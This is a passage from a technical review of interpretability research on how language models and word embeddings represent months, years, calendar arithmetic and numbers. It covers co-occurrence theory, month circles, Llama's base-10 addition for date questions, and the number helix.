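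With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the eigenvalues are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Centring leaves only the two ring dimensions, so the seasons form a square in a plane, with winter at (0.71, 0), spring at (0, 0.71), summer at (−0.71, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.71). Neighbouring seasons are 1 unit apart and opposite seasons are 1.41 units apart, as on a circle.

If all pairs of seasons are equally similar, so that a = b = c, the eigenvalues are 1 + 3c and three copies of 1 − c. The seasons then form a regular tetrahedron, which varies equally in every direction. A plot of the top two components would therefore show the tetrahedron from an arbitrary angle, and any order in the plot would come from noise.

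| Similarity to neighbours (a) | Similarity to opposite (b) | Ring eigenvalues | Alternating eigenvalue | Share of variation in the ring plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9 | 53% |

The ring comes first whenever a is larger than b, however small the difference. But in the second row the ring plane holds 75% of the variation, which is hard to tell from the 67% expected of unrelated entries. In the last row, opposite seasons co-occur more than neighbours do, as they might in text about the summer and winter Olympics. The first component then puts summer and winter on one side and spring and autumn on the other. The seasons form a cycle in all four rows, so a cycle in the world produces a circle in the vectors only if people tend to mention neighbours together.

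Other patterns of co-occurrence give other shapes. If spring appeared mainly with summer, and autumn mainly with winter, the first component would separate the warm half of the year from the cold half, like the first split in a tree. Karkada and colleagues left hierarchies unexplained, but *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* extends the theory to them by proving that, under certain conditions, the leading eigenvectors separate the broad branches of a taxonomy first and then the finer ones.

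### Sequences with two ends

Historical years have an order but do not repeat. "December" often appears near "January", but "2020" has no special connection to "1700". Each entry in the matrix for years still depends only on the gap between two years, but the rows do not wrap round, so the simple argument for circulant matrices does not apply.

Karkada and colleagues solved this case for co-occurrence that falls off exponentially, C(Δx) = exp(−|Δx|/σ). Here Δx is the gap between two years on a scale from −1 to 1, and σ sets how slowly co-occurrence fades. The eigenvectors are again waves, but on a line they do not have to complete a whole number of cycles, so their frequencies are irregular and sines and cosines no longer share eigenvalues. The first component roughly orders the years from earliest to latest, and the second separates the middle years from both ends. Plotted together, they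 form an arc whose ends bend towards each other without meeting.

For both months and years, when the set has many members, a wave of frequency k has an amplitude of √(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)), so higher-frequency waves are weaker. *Semantic phonons: lattice vibrations in AI internals*, a LessWrong post, points out that physicists use the same mathematics for vibrating atoms in a crystal. Months correspond to atoms in a ring, and years correspond to atoms in a chain with loose ends.

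The theory also explains why linear probes can read a date from a model's vectors. Adding up waves can approximate a straight line, and a probe on the top r components has r waves to add. For a sequence such as years, the theory gives an upper bound on the squared error, and this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r. Karkada and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia embeddings for the years after 1900, training each probe on 60 years and testing it on 60 others. The error on the training years fell as predicted until r reached 60. At that point the probe could fit its training data perfectly, and its error on the other years rose sharply.

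### How well the theory fits real text

Karkada and colleagues measured co-occurrence in 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. M* for two months did depend mostly on the gap between them and closely followed an exponential curve. The main exception was a month's co-occurrence with itself. This does not affect the waves, because adding the same amount to every diagonal entry raises all the eigenvalues equally and does not change the eigenvectors.

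They then used the fitted curve to predict the layout of the months and compared the prediction with Wikipedia embeddings and with vectors from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Both sets of vectors matched the predicted ring well, including its saddle shape. When the researchers treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the embeddings of all 365 dates followed the predicted curves too.

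*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) derives the same result from group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, and tests it on text8, a much smaller sample of Wikipedia with 17 million words. Averaging the matrix's 78 distinct entries by gap leaves only seven numbers, which still account for 87% of the variation between entries.

The eigenvalues were 2.17 and 1.59 for the first pair of waves and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second. Perfect symmetry would make the two numbers in each pair equal, so the calendar pattern in text8 is clear but uneven. The typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 degrees on the second, compared with the 30 and 60 degrees predicted by the theory. Across both circles, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual position of a month was 0.96, where 1 is a perfect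 match. Shuffling the month labels reduced it to 0.35.

The match to word embeddings is a weaker test than it seems, because both groups computed the embeddings directly from the eigenvectors of M*, as the 2025 result permits, instead of training word2vec in the usual way. Once the co-occurrence table is nearly circulant, the circle follows by algebra. The real discoveries are that the table is nearly circulant in ordinary text and that a language model trained in a different way has the same layout.

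Some departures from the theory are easy to explain. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years that they do not follow the same pattern as the others. In Gemma, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have unusually similar activations because the model reads numbers one digit at a time. The simplest version of the proof also assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but in Wikipedia about half are negative. Karkada and colleagues give a version that allows for negative eigenvalues, but their fitted curve still predicts only the relative sizes of the waves and usually gets the overall scale wrong.

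### Deleting every pair of months

If the circle came only from months appearing near other months, removing those co-occurrences should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting M* to 0 for every pair of months, as if the months appeared together exactly as often as would be expected by chance. They left the rest of the 25,000-word matrix unchanged and computed new 1,000-dimensional embeddings.

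The months still formed a circle in the correct order, and the dot products of their vectors were close to the co-occurrence values the researchers had deleted.

The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more often with "August". December and January have similar relations to thousands of other words, so they get similar vectors even if they never appear together. The limit of 1,000 dimensions matters because vectors with a dimension for every word could, in the simplest version of the theory, reproduce the deleted zeros exactly. With far fewer dimensions, they can keep only the strongest patterns in the whole matrix, including the seasons.

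To see how many other words were needed, the researchers built a matrix from the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again with no information about pairs of months. Ten words were enough to recover the correct circular order, and a hundred gave a very accurate reconstruction. The order was lost when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no connection to the time of year.

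The choice of seasonal words makes this result a little less impressive. The researchers ranked words by how strongly their relations to the twelve months followed a wave with one cycle a year. This calculation used the months' places in the calendar, so the chosen words are bound to favour the calendar order to some extent. A useful control would be to scramble the months, choose the words that best fit the scrambled order, and see whether that order came back as well. However, words drawn at random from the vocabulary, without any such selection, also reduced the error as their number grew, though more slowly.

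Karkada and colleagues explain the robustness with a model in which the time of year, t, affects many words at once. Each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is a bump that is highest at zero. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on the gap between their peaks. The matrix for all seasonal words, months included, is then circulant. Its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while deleting the month pairs changes only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, the deletion makes almost no difference to the leading eigenvectors.

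The circle depends on the wider vocabulary as well as on the months themselves. Each month's row in the matrix has 25,000 entries, and only 12 of them concern months. This suggests that some small fixed sets could have more robust layouts than others. If a set's order affects few other words, its layout should depend much more on its members appearing together, but Karkada and colleagues ran the deletion test only on months.

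The word-statistics model may also explain why "winter" lies between December and January on Mistral's circle of months, since a word used most around the turn of the year should fall there.

The deletion test has two further limits. First, the researchers edited a table of statistics instead of removing sentences from a training set. Removing every sentence that mentions two months would also remove the other words in those sentences, and would push M* for those pairs towards −2 instead of 0. Second, they did not train a language model on the edited data, so it is only an inference that a transformer would still represent the months as a circle.

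### The two meanings of "May"

"May" is both a month and a common verb, and a word embedding model has to represent both with one vector. In text8, which is all lowercase, Storan and colleagues counted 19,115 uses of "may", about six times as many as for any other month.

The extra uses of "may" as a verb distort M* because they raise the number of co-occurrences expected by chance. Suppose the month of May appears near "June" six times as often as chance predicts, which gives an M* of about 1.43. If the verb makes the word six times as common without adding any appearances near "June", the observed rate will equal the chance rate, and M* will drop to 0. This will pull the vector for "may" away from those of the other months.

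Because "may" is also a verb, Karkada and colleagues left May out when they computed the principal components of the months. Storan and colleagues tried to separate the two meanings. They kept a use of "may" only if the word before it was a digit, the next two words were both digits, or a neighbouring word was another month. This left 3,129 uses, a count similar to those of the other months. The average match between the predicted and actual positions rose from 0.90 to 0.96, so the ambiguity of "may" had caused a large share of the theory's error.

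A language model can separate the meanings of a word like "May" if the prompt gives it enough information. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the names of the months alone, May was out of place on the circle in every layer. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", May started out of place but moved towards its proper position through successive layers.

This correction fits the idea behind the theory, since the month sense of "May" belongs on the circle. But the theory covers only fixed word vectors, so it cannot describe how a vector changes between layers, which Karkada and colleagues name as a limitation.

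### From word embeddings to transformers

The theory does not work equally well for all word embeddings. *Semantic phonons* tested 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and found that the months formed a loose arc, mostly out of order. The weekdays did not form a circle either, though the compass directions formed one fairly well. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model than the one Karkada and colleagues used, all three sets formed recognisable circles in mostly the correct order. For each set, the post shows the layer and pair of components that gave the best fit, so the circles look somewhat cleaner than they would in a typical plot.

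The post attributes the GloVe result to the small number of dimensions, because the exact formulas need at least as many dimensions as the matrix has independent patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, since Karkada and colleagues recovered the months with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, and their theory of shared seasonal words suggests that compression can even help. GloVe also used different training text, a different training method and a much larger vocabulary. Nobody has yet separated these causes.

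Other evidence suggests that the principle extends beyond word2vec. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) develops a similar theory for models trained to predict the next token, in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found an ordered circle of months in a small two-layer transformer.

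In a full-sized transformer, co-occurrence seems to be a good first approximation, but it gets worse as the model learns to use context. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged how much information each attention head moves from one word to another across a large body of text. They combined these averages with the model's own MLPs to predict how each word's average vector changes from layer to layer. The predictions were accurate for models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, and more accurate than those of a version built from co-occurrence counts.

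However, average attention correlated strongly with co-occurrence, which may be why a theory of word counts works so well for language models. The relationship is closest early in training. Adler and colleagues tested three sizes of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints, by replacing every attention head with its average behaviour. In early checkpoints, this did not change the models' prediction error on real text. The real heads diverged from their averages later, around the time the models began to copy patterns from their prompts. A circle of months could therefore form early from simple statistics and remain while the model learns more complicated ways to use it.

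A model can also learn a meaningful geometry from inputs that share no next words. *Beyond Co-occurence* describes an artificial, controlled experiment in which no two inputs had the same correct output, so the usual statistics gave the model no reason to represent any of them similarly. Inputs with common attributes still clustered early in training. With enough capacity and training time, the clusters disappeared and all the representations became equally far apart.

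The theory also does not explain how a model answers questions about the calendar. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) found that in OLMo-2-7B, another model with public checkpoints, the geometry of the months formed long before the model could answer questions such as what comes three months after March. That order is expected if the layout comes from word statistics and the ability to calculate has to be learned separately. Even a model that can answer such questions may not use the circle to do so. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses ordinary addition instead.

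## Calendar questions: whether the circle does the computing

The most detailed study so far found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by turning August into the number 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. It does not start at August on a circle of months and turn halfway round to February. Small networks trained only on this kind of sum do work by rotation, so it was natural to expect the same of language models.

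### Adding by rotation

Modular addition is addition that starts again after a fixed number. On a circle of months, January is at 30 degrees, February at 60, and so on up to December at 360. Adding six months to August means starting at 240 degrees and turning another 180. The total of 420 degrees points in the same direction as 60 degrees, which is February. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the circle-wrapping trick. The network only has to add angles, because a circle repeats every 360 degrees.

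Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does this. They trained it on addition modulo 113, using 30% of all possible pairs of numbers. The network first memorised those pairs, and much later in training it began to answer the others correctly too. Its method for adding a and b has three steps:

1. Turn each number into the sine and cosine of an angle, wa or wb, where w is a multiple of 360/113 degrees.
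2. Combine them with the standard formulas cos(wa + wb) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb and sin(wa + wb) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

A single circle with a step of 360/113 degrees between neighbouring numbers would not separate the answers well. The correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network instead used five circles, on which the step is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

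When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. Removing all the others slightly improved its performance. This is much stronger evidence than a picture of a circle, because it shows that the network's answers depend on the circles.

A language model learns under very different conditions, including exposure to a great deal of ordinary arithmetic, where 6 + 8 is 14 and does not wrap round. Even small networks do not always learn the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can produce different circuits.

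### Crossing the end of the year

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about months, weekdays and the 24-hour clock. They paired every starting point with every offset up to two full cycles, so the month questions went up to "twenty-four months after December".

Llama did much worse when the count went past the end of the cycle, as in "four months after November". If the model rotated a circle, that question should be no harder than "four months after January".

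| Task | Offsets up to one cycle | Offsets of one to two cycles | Answer before the end of the cycle | Answer past the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 82% | 49% | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 51% | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 97% | 45% | 100% | 61% |

The last two columns exaggerate the effect, because questions that go past the end also tend to have larger offsets. With offsets of twelve months or less, 66 of the 144 month questions stay within the year, and Llama answered all of them correctly. Its overall score of 82% means it got about 52 of the other 78 right, or two thirds, so the gap is smaller than in those columns but still large.

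The difficulty also depends on the model and the prompt. Llama 3 8B, the previous version, made only one mistake on the month questions of Engels and colleagues, but those questions were worded differently and the scoring compared only the names of months. In the newer study, accuracy on months fell to 19% when the question asked when a pregnant woman would give birth. The errors suggest that the cycle has a beginning and an end for Llama 3.1, but they can't show how the model calculates.

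### Finding where the inputs meet

Feucht and colleagues looked for the calculation using distributed alignment search, which learns which few directions in an activation hold a particular piece of information. For example, one prompt might ask for six months after October and another for two months after April. If a set of directions holds only the starting month, copying their contents from the October prompt to the April one should make the model answer "December", which is two months after October. The search adjusts the directions until such swaps work on 3,584 training pairs, then tests them on 512 others.

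The researchers ran this search at the last token of the prompt, separately for the starting month, the offset and the answer. They did the same for weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6+8=". Just before the MLP in layer 18 of the model's 32 layers, they could swap the starting month in 93% of tests and the offset in 98%. Just after it, success for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could swap the answer in 85% of tests. Weekdays and hours showed the same change at the same layer.

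Plain addition followed a similar pattern, although its two inputs were harder to separate. Input swaps worked in only 62% and 64% of tests, while answer swaps worked in 97%.

This search shows where the information is but not much about its shape. It used eight dimensions for weekdays, and seven unrelated entries need only six, so a plain list of days would pass the test as well as a circle would.

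The researchers therefore looked for the circle directly, using the same kind of probe as Engels and colleagues. At the token naming the starting month or day, they found a circle throughout the model. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present at layer 18. The probes covered only the top five principal components, so they could have missed a faint circle in other directions. The researchers ran a more direct test by swapping information between calendar questions and ordinary sums.

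### August becomes 8, and 14 becomes February

If Llama answers "six months after August" by ordinary addition, its activation at layer 18 should contain the number 14 (8 + 6). Feucht and colleagues tested this by copying the answer's part of the activation from that question into an unrelated sum. The model then tended to output 14, whatever the sum was.

Across all month questions, the model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, including those in which it added a hundred and gave, for example, 114 instead of 14. The researchers suggest that calendar questions never need a hundreds digit, so the copied information may leave it unset. The swap never made the model more likely to name a month.

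The most informative cases are pairs of questions with the same answer. Counting January as 1, "two months after January" has a sum of 3 and "fourteen months after January" has a sum of 15, and both lead to March. On a circle of months, both answers would be the same point, so the two sums would be indistinguishable. But copying the activations from each question into an addition problem produced 3 and 15, which shows that Llama had not yet reduced the total to a month at this stage.

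The test also shows that when Llama gets a month question wrong, it has often done the addition correctly and then failed to convert the total into a month. For example, twenty months after October is June, which the model should reach through 10 + 20 = 30. Llama gets this question wrong, but copying its activation into a sum can still produce 30. Across the month questions it answered incorrectly, 63% of swaps produced the correct total.

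Swaps in the other direction also worked. When the researchers copied the activation from "6+8=" into a month question, Llama tended to answer "February". At layer 18, such swaps were at least 40% accurate for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they were about as accurate as the model normally is, and their accuracy fell for large totals in much the same way.

These swaps come close to the test proposed at the start for whether a model computes with a shared layout. An activation from a sum that mentions no month leads to the correct month, which would be unexpected if Llama used a separate table of facts for each month. Llama seems to compute with a shared layout of numbers rather than the circle of months.

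The results for weekdays are less consistent. Monday would naturally be 1, but the swaps gave totals that were four too high, as if Monday were 5. A later experiment worked best with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers chose both numberings after seeing results, and they say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days. Choosing a numbering afterwards weakens the evidence, since a random pattern has several chances to match. The case for weekdays therefore depends more on the neurons that do the adding.

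### The 28 neurons that add

An MLP consists of many units called neurons, each of which adds its own direction to the residual stream, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons at layer 18 whose directions lay largely within the part of the activation that holds the answer to a sum. They found 28, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP. Using the same cut-off, they found 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

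They then switched neurons off by setting their output to zero. In the table, "only the 28" means that they switched off all the neurons in the layer 18 MLP except those 28 and left the rest of the model unchanged. The calendar figures are for offsets up to one cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 | Without the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
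| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The same few neurons clearly matter for all four tasks, including weekdays. Accuracy without them is still far above chance, so they are not the whole mechanism. The researchers chose the cut-off by eye and think it excluded some neurons needed for large sums.

These neurons work with circles, as the small network trained on modular addition does, but their circles represent numbers in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, not 7, 12 or 24. Language models use the same Fourier features for ordinary numbers. For August plus six (8 + 6 = 14), the cycle of 2 indicates an even total, and the cycles of 5 and 10 indicate a remainder of 4. The cycle of 20 separates 14 from 4 and 24.

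Each neuron in a group contributes a vector in the plane of the group's circle, and the vectors add up to one that points to the total. Many of the neurons multiply two values, one that depends on the starting hour and one that depends on the offset. In one neuron, the first value responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, such as 15:00, and the second responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five, such as six or eleven hours. About 17 of the 28 neurons for hours work this way.

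Two of the neurons track whether the total is odd or even, which is a cycle of length two. Switching off only those two moved probability from the correct month to the months next to it, so short cycles seem to make the answer more precise.

The researchers also trained probes to read each cycle from plain sums, then used the same directions to try to set the total in calendar questions. For "four months after March", the total is 7 and the answer is July, so setting the total to 6 should produce "June". Averaged over all prompts, the model's answers followed the chosen total for months, weekdays and hours.

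However, this worked well only when the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. Results also varied by prompt: steering "seven months after January" worked for most totals, but "three months after January" mostly failed. The directions affect the answer, but such a large change takes the activation far outside its normal range. The researchers conclude that these features at layer 18 may not be enough to override the rest of the calculation. The swaps are better evidence for how Llama normally works, because they use values the model produced.

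### What the month circle still does

Engels and colleagues changed a model's answer by moving the starting day or month to another position on its circle. They made this change at the token that names the day or month, before the model copies that information to the last token, where Llama 3.1 does its addition. The newer experiment changed a different stage, which may explain why its findings seem to contradict theirs.

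Both results fit a sequence in which the model uses the circle to identify the starting month, converts that month to a number, and then adds. If someone moved August to October's position on the circle, the model would add 6 to 10 instead of 8 and answer "April". Changing the position would therefore change the answer, even though the model doesn't add by rotating around the circle.

The same sequence means that the steering experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues do not show how the model found the answer. They steered late in the model, after the addition was over, so they changed a finished answer from one day to another.

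The circle could still help Llama convert a sum such as 14 into February, a step that nobody has explained. Feucht and colleagues did not study this conversion, where many of the model's errors arise. The circle of answers appears a few layers after the addition, so it may be part of the conversion or only its result.

There is also some evidence that a circle helps models learn calendar arithmetic. Hong and colleagues fine-tuned partly trained models while pulling the vectors for a set's members towards a chosen shape, such as a circle for a cycle or a line for an ordered list. Of the 36 sets they tried, only numbers and months showed a reliable improvement, excluding results from shapes that gave away the answers. A circle might help because the model rotates it, or because it keeps the months distinct and in order, which would make them easier to number.

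The main limitation is that the detailed evidence for base-10 addition in calendar questions comes from one model. Engels and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, either of which could use another method. The questions were also all of one kind, and a model might use a different process to find "four months before July" or the number of months between July and September.

### One set of dates, several shapes

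Llama 3.1 represents a month as a point on a circle at one token and as part of a decimal sum at another. The layout of dates also depended on the question in the experiments by Tiblias and colleagues described earlier, which involved no arithmetic.

Their method, supervised multidimensional scaling, turns each candidate shape into a set of distances between labels. For dates, the label is the position in the year, from 0 for 1 January to 1 for 31 December. Two dates whose labels differ by δ are δ apart on a line and 2 sin(πδ) apart on a circle. The method places points at those distances and fits a linear map W that sends each activation x as close as possible to its point. The remaining error, on prompts left out of the fitting, is called stress:

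S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance that the shape implies for prompts i and j, and the sums cover all pairs of prompts. Stress is 0 for a perfect fit. The implied distances differ most between shapes for pairs of dates such as 1 January and 31 December, which are at opposite ends of a line but at the same place on a circle.

The researchers compared seven shapes. The table gives scores for five of them in Llama 3.2 3B, at the last token of the prompt. The scores are −log S, so higher is better. The duration questions asked whose activity would end first, for activities lasting from one day to four years.

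| Shape | Dates ("who was first?") | Seasons ("who did it in spring?") | Durations ("whose ends first?") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1.85 | 6.31 | 1.87 |
| Line with logarithmic spacing | 1.23 | 6.23 | **2.94** |
| Semicircle | 2.15 | 6.55 | 2.10 |
| Circle | **2.27** | 6.52 | 1.87 |
| Separate clusters | 0.46 | **6.85** | 1.16 |

A circle fits best when the model has to put dates in order, and clusters fit best when it has to sort them by season. But the season scores are high for every shape, because the only labels are the four seasons and a linear map can fit four well-separated groups to almost any shape, as with the probes discussed earlier. The problem is worse for a question about warm and cold months, which has only two groups, so most of the shapes got exactly the same score.

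The season result is therefore good evidence that the model has grouped the dates by season, but weak evidence that the four groups are unrelated. It also doesn't show that the circle of dates has disappeared, because the researchers used day-of-year labels for one question and season labels for the other. They could test this directly by looking for the day-of-year circle in the prompts about seasons.

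For durations, the best shape was a line on which equal steps represent equal ratios, so the step from one day to two days was about as large as the step from one year to two years. All seven models in the repeated comparison gave this result, both for durations and for how often people did things, from daily to once every six years.

Tiblias and colleagues say that this spacing could be an artefact of their dataset. Their list included every length from one to ten days but only a few lengths over a year, so the labels were spaced roughly logarithmically. On a linear scale from one day to four years, everything up to a month would fall in the first 2%. Repeating the test with evenly spaced durations would be a useful check.

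### Near-ties, noise and accuracy

The circle's lead for dates is small. In the table, a semicircle comes within 0.12 of it, and the discrete circle, which is not shown, comes within 0.06. In the researchers' first round of tests, the best shape was often statistically indistinguishable from the next two or three. They then resampled the data 500 times and found a clear best shape for every question except the one about warm and cold months.

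Resampling can show that a ranking is stable for a given set of prompts, but it adds no new prompts, and with enough resamples even a tiny difference will look statistically significant. Saying that dates have a curved layout is safer than naming one exact curve. Tiblias and colleagues also suggest that models may build several valid layouts at once and use different ones for different tasks.

Shuffling the labels showed which shapes were not just a product of the fitting. In Llama 3.2 3B, shuffling lowered the circle's score for dates from 1.93 to 1.00. For times of day, the score fell only from 1.21 to 0.99, so there was little evidence of a circle at the last token, although the model had a clear one at the token for the time itself.

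In the noise test described earlier, disturbing as few as two dimensions at the date token reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B. Noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless the subspace had around a hundred dimensions or more. The noise did the most damage in the first layer, which may be because the model has already copied the date to other tokens by later layers.

If noise in the circle of months harms a model's performance, that does not prove the model computes with the circle. The base-10 results illustrate why, since the noise would also harm a model that uses the circle only to tell August from October before converting them to numbers.

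Tiblias and colleagues found that better-formed layouts went with more accurate answers, which is one more reason to think that models use these shapes. The correlation was 0.51 across tasks and three Llama models, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. They found this correlation only in those three models, which were also the only ones to do better than chance. Across the three small models in their main comparison, which came from different families, the correlation was −0.03.

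Part of the correlation may come from differences between the tasks. Questions with few possible labels, such as the four seasons, produce high layout scores in every model and may also be easier to answer. Comparing models on the same question avoids this problem, and in those comparisons a high layout score does not always come with accurate answers. On the season question, Qwen2.5-3B had the best-formed layout of the five main models, scoring 8.50 against 7.03 for Llama 3.2 3B, but its answers were no better than guesses.

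## Numbers: digits, cycles of ten and magnitude

The whole numbers are infinite, but two sets within them are closed categories: the ten digits and the numbers that have their own token. The second set depends on the model. Llama 3 has one token for each number from 0 to 999, GPT-J (an older open model) has one for each number from 0 to 361, and Mistral 7B has tokens only for the ten digits.

The models that researchers have examined arrange numbers by several properties at once, including size and last digit, rather than storing them as unrelated entries. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that Llama reuses its number addition for dates, so this arrangement matters for more than sums.

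### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, fitted one formula to the number activations of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B:

h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)]

Here a is the number and h(a) is the activation at its token. Each sine and cosine pair is a Fourier feature that repeats every T numbers, and the matrix C gives each entry in the list its own direction in the activation. With a single period, the numbers would lie on an ordinary helix, circling an axis while moving steadily along it. Kantamneni and Tegmark also use "helix" for a version with several circles and one shared axis.

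GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 repeat most clearly at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They also repeat strongly at a period of 100, but the case for including that period rests partly on the assumption that it matters because people write numbers in base 10.

The table gives the position of four numbers on each circle and along the axis.

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Linear axis |
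|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 97.2° | 27 |
| 28 | 0° | 216° | 288° | 100.8° | 28 |
| 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 133.2° | 37 |
| 64 | 0° | 288° | 144° | 230.4° | 64 |

The numbers 27 and 37 have the same angle on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, because their difference of ten is a whole number of turns on each. They differ by 36 degrees on the period-100 circle and by 10 along the linear axis. The numbers 27 and 28 are close together on the period-100 circle and the linear axis, but they are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle. The short cycles therefore separate neighbouring numbers that would be easy to confuse on a line alone. Kantamneni and Tegmark give preliminary evidence that GPT-J would add much less accurately using only the line, because its linear representation is noisy.

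The last row shows how a model could use this layout to add, through the kind of rotation that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network. On each circle, the angles of 27 and 37 add up to the angle of 64, ignoring full turns.

### Testing the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activations for the numbers 0 through 99 to their first 100 principal components and found C by linear regression. With four periods the formula has nine terms, but the sine at period 2 is zero for every whole number, leaving eight. A hundred unrelated entries would span 99 dimensions, so a limit of eight is much tighter than the limit of five was for the seven weekdays. The fit worked about as well when the researchers held some data back, and a helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no effect on the model's answers.

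Their main test was a form of patching. They gave the model a sum such as 52 + 14, replaced the activation for 52 with the helix's version of the activation for 27, and measured how much the logit for 41 rose. The table shows the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J for the helix, the real activation, the top nine principal components, and a polynomial with nine terms.

| Task | Real activation | Nine components | Helix | Polynomial |
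|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix has 86% of the effect of the real activation. It also outperforms the nine components, even though they capture as much variation as any nine directions can. The components do better in the last three tasks, so the activation must contain something useful that the helix leaves out.

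Hong and colleagues pulled number activations towards a helix during training, just as they pulled month activations towards a circle. In a small model trained on little arithmetic, this raised accuracy on new addition problems, averaged over training, from 18% to 70%. A helix with the numbers shuffled made learning worse, and the correct helix hurt multiplication, so a helix seems to suit addition in particular.

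How the models combine two helices is less clear. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices and only suppose that it uses the trigonometric formulas for adding angles. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

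### Why different models have the same cycles

Many models share these cycles. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings (the initial token vectors) of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families and found that every pair had the same 63 strongest frequencies. They also applied probes built from sine waves to numbers in ordinary sentences about topics such as medicine and cooking. In most cases the probes identified more than 90% of the numbers, including numbers they were not trained on. Some models are exceptions, such as OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings did not follow the pattern when tested in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025).

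In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, several other kinds of network and classical word embeddings. The same peaks appeared in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 300 more often than nearby numbers. A network could therefore show these peaks merely because it has learned which numbers are common.

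Fu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder, such as its last digit, from its embedding. They trained networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, or on altered versions of that text. All the networks and embeddings in the table had peaks at the usual periods. The scores measure how well the probe read the last digit, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

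| Network or embedding | Training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Original | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet (a newer recurrent network) | Original | 78 |
| word2vec | Original | 29 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent network) | Original | About 0 |
| Transformer | At most one number in each passage | 45 |
| Transformer | Passages cut to two tokens | 41 |
| Transformer | Numbers swapped between passages | 29 |
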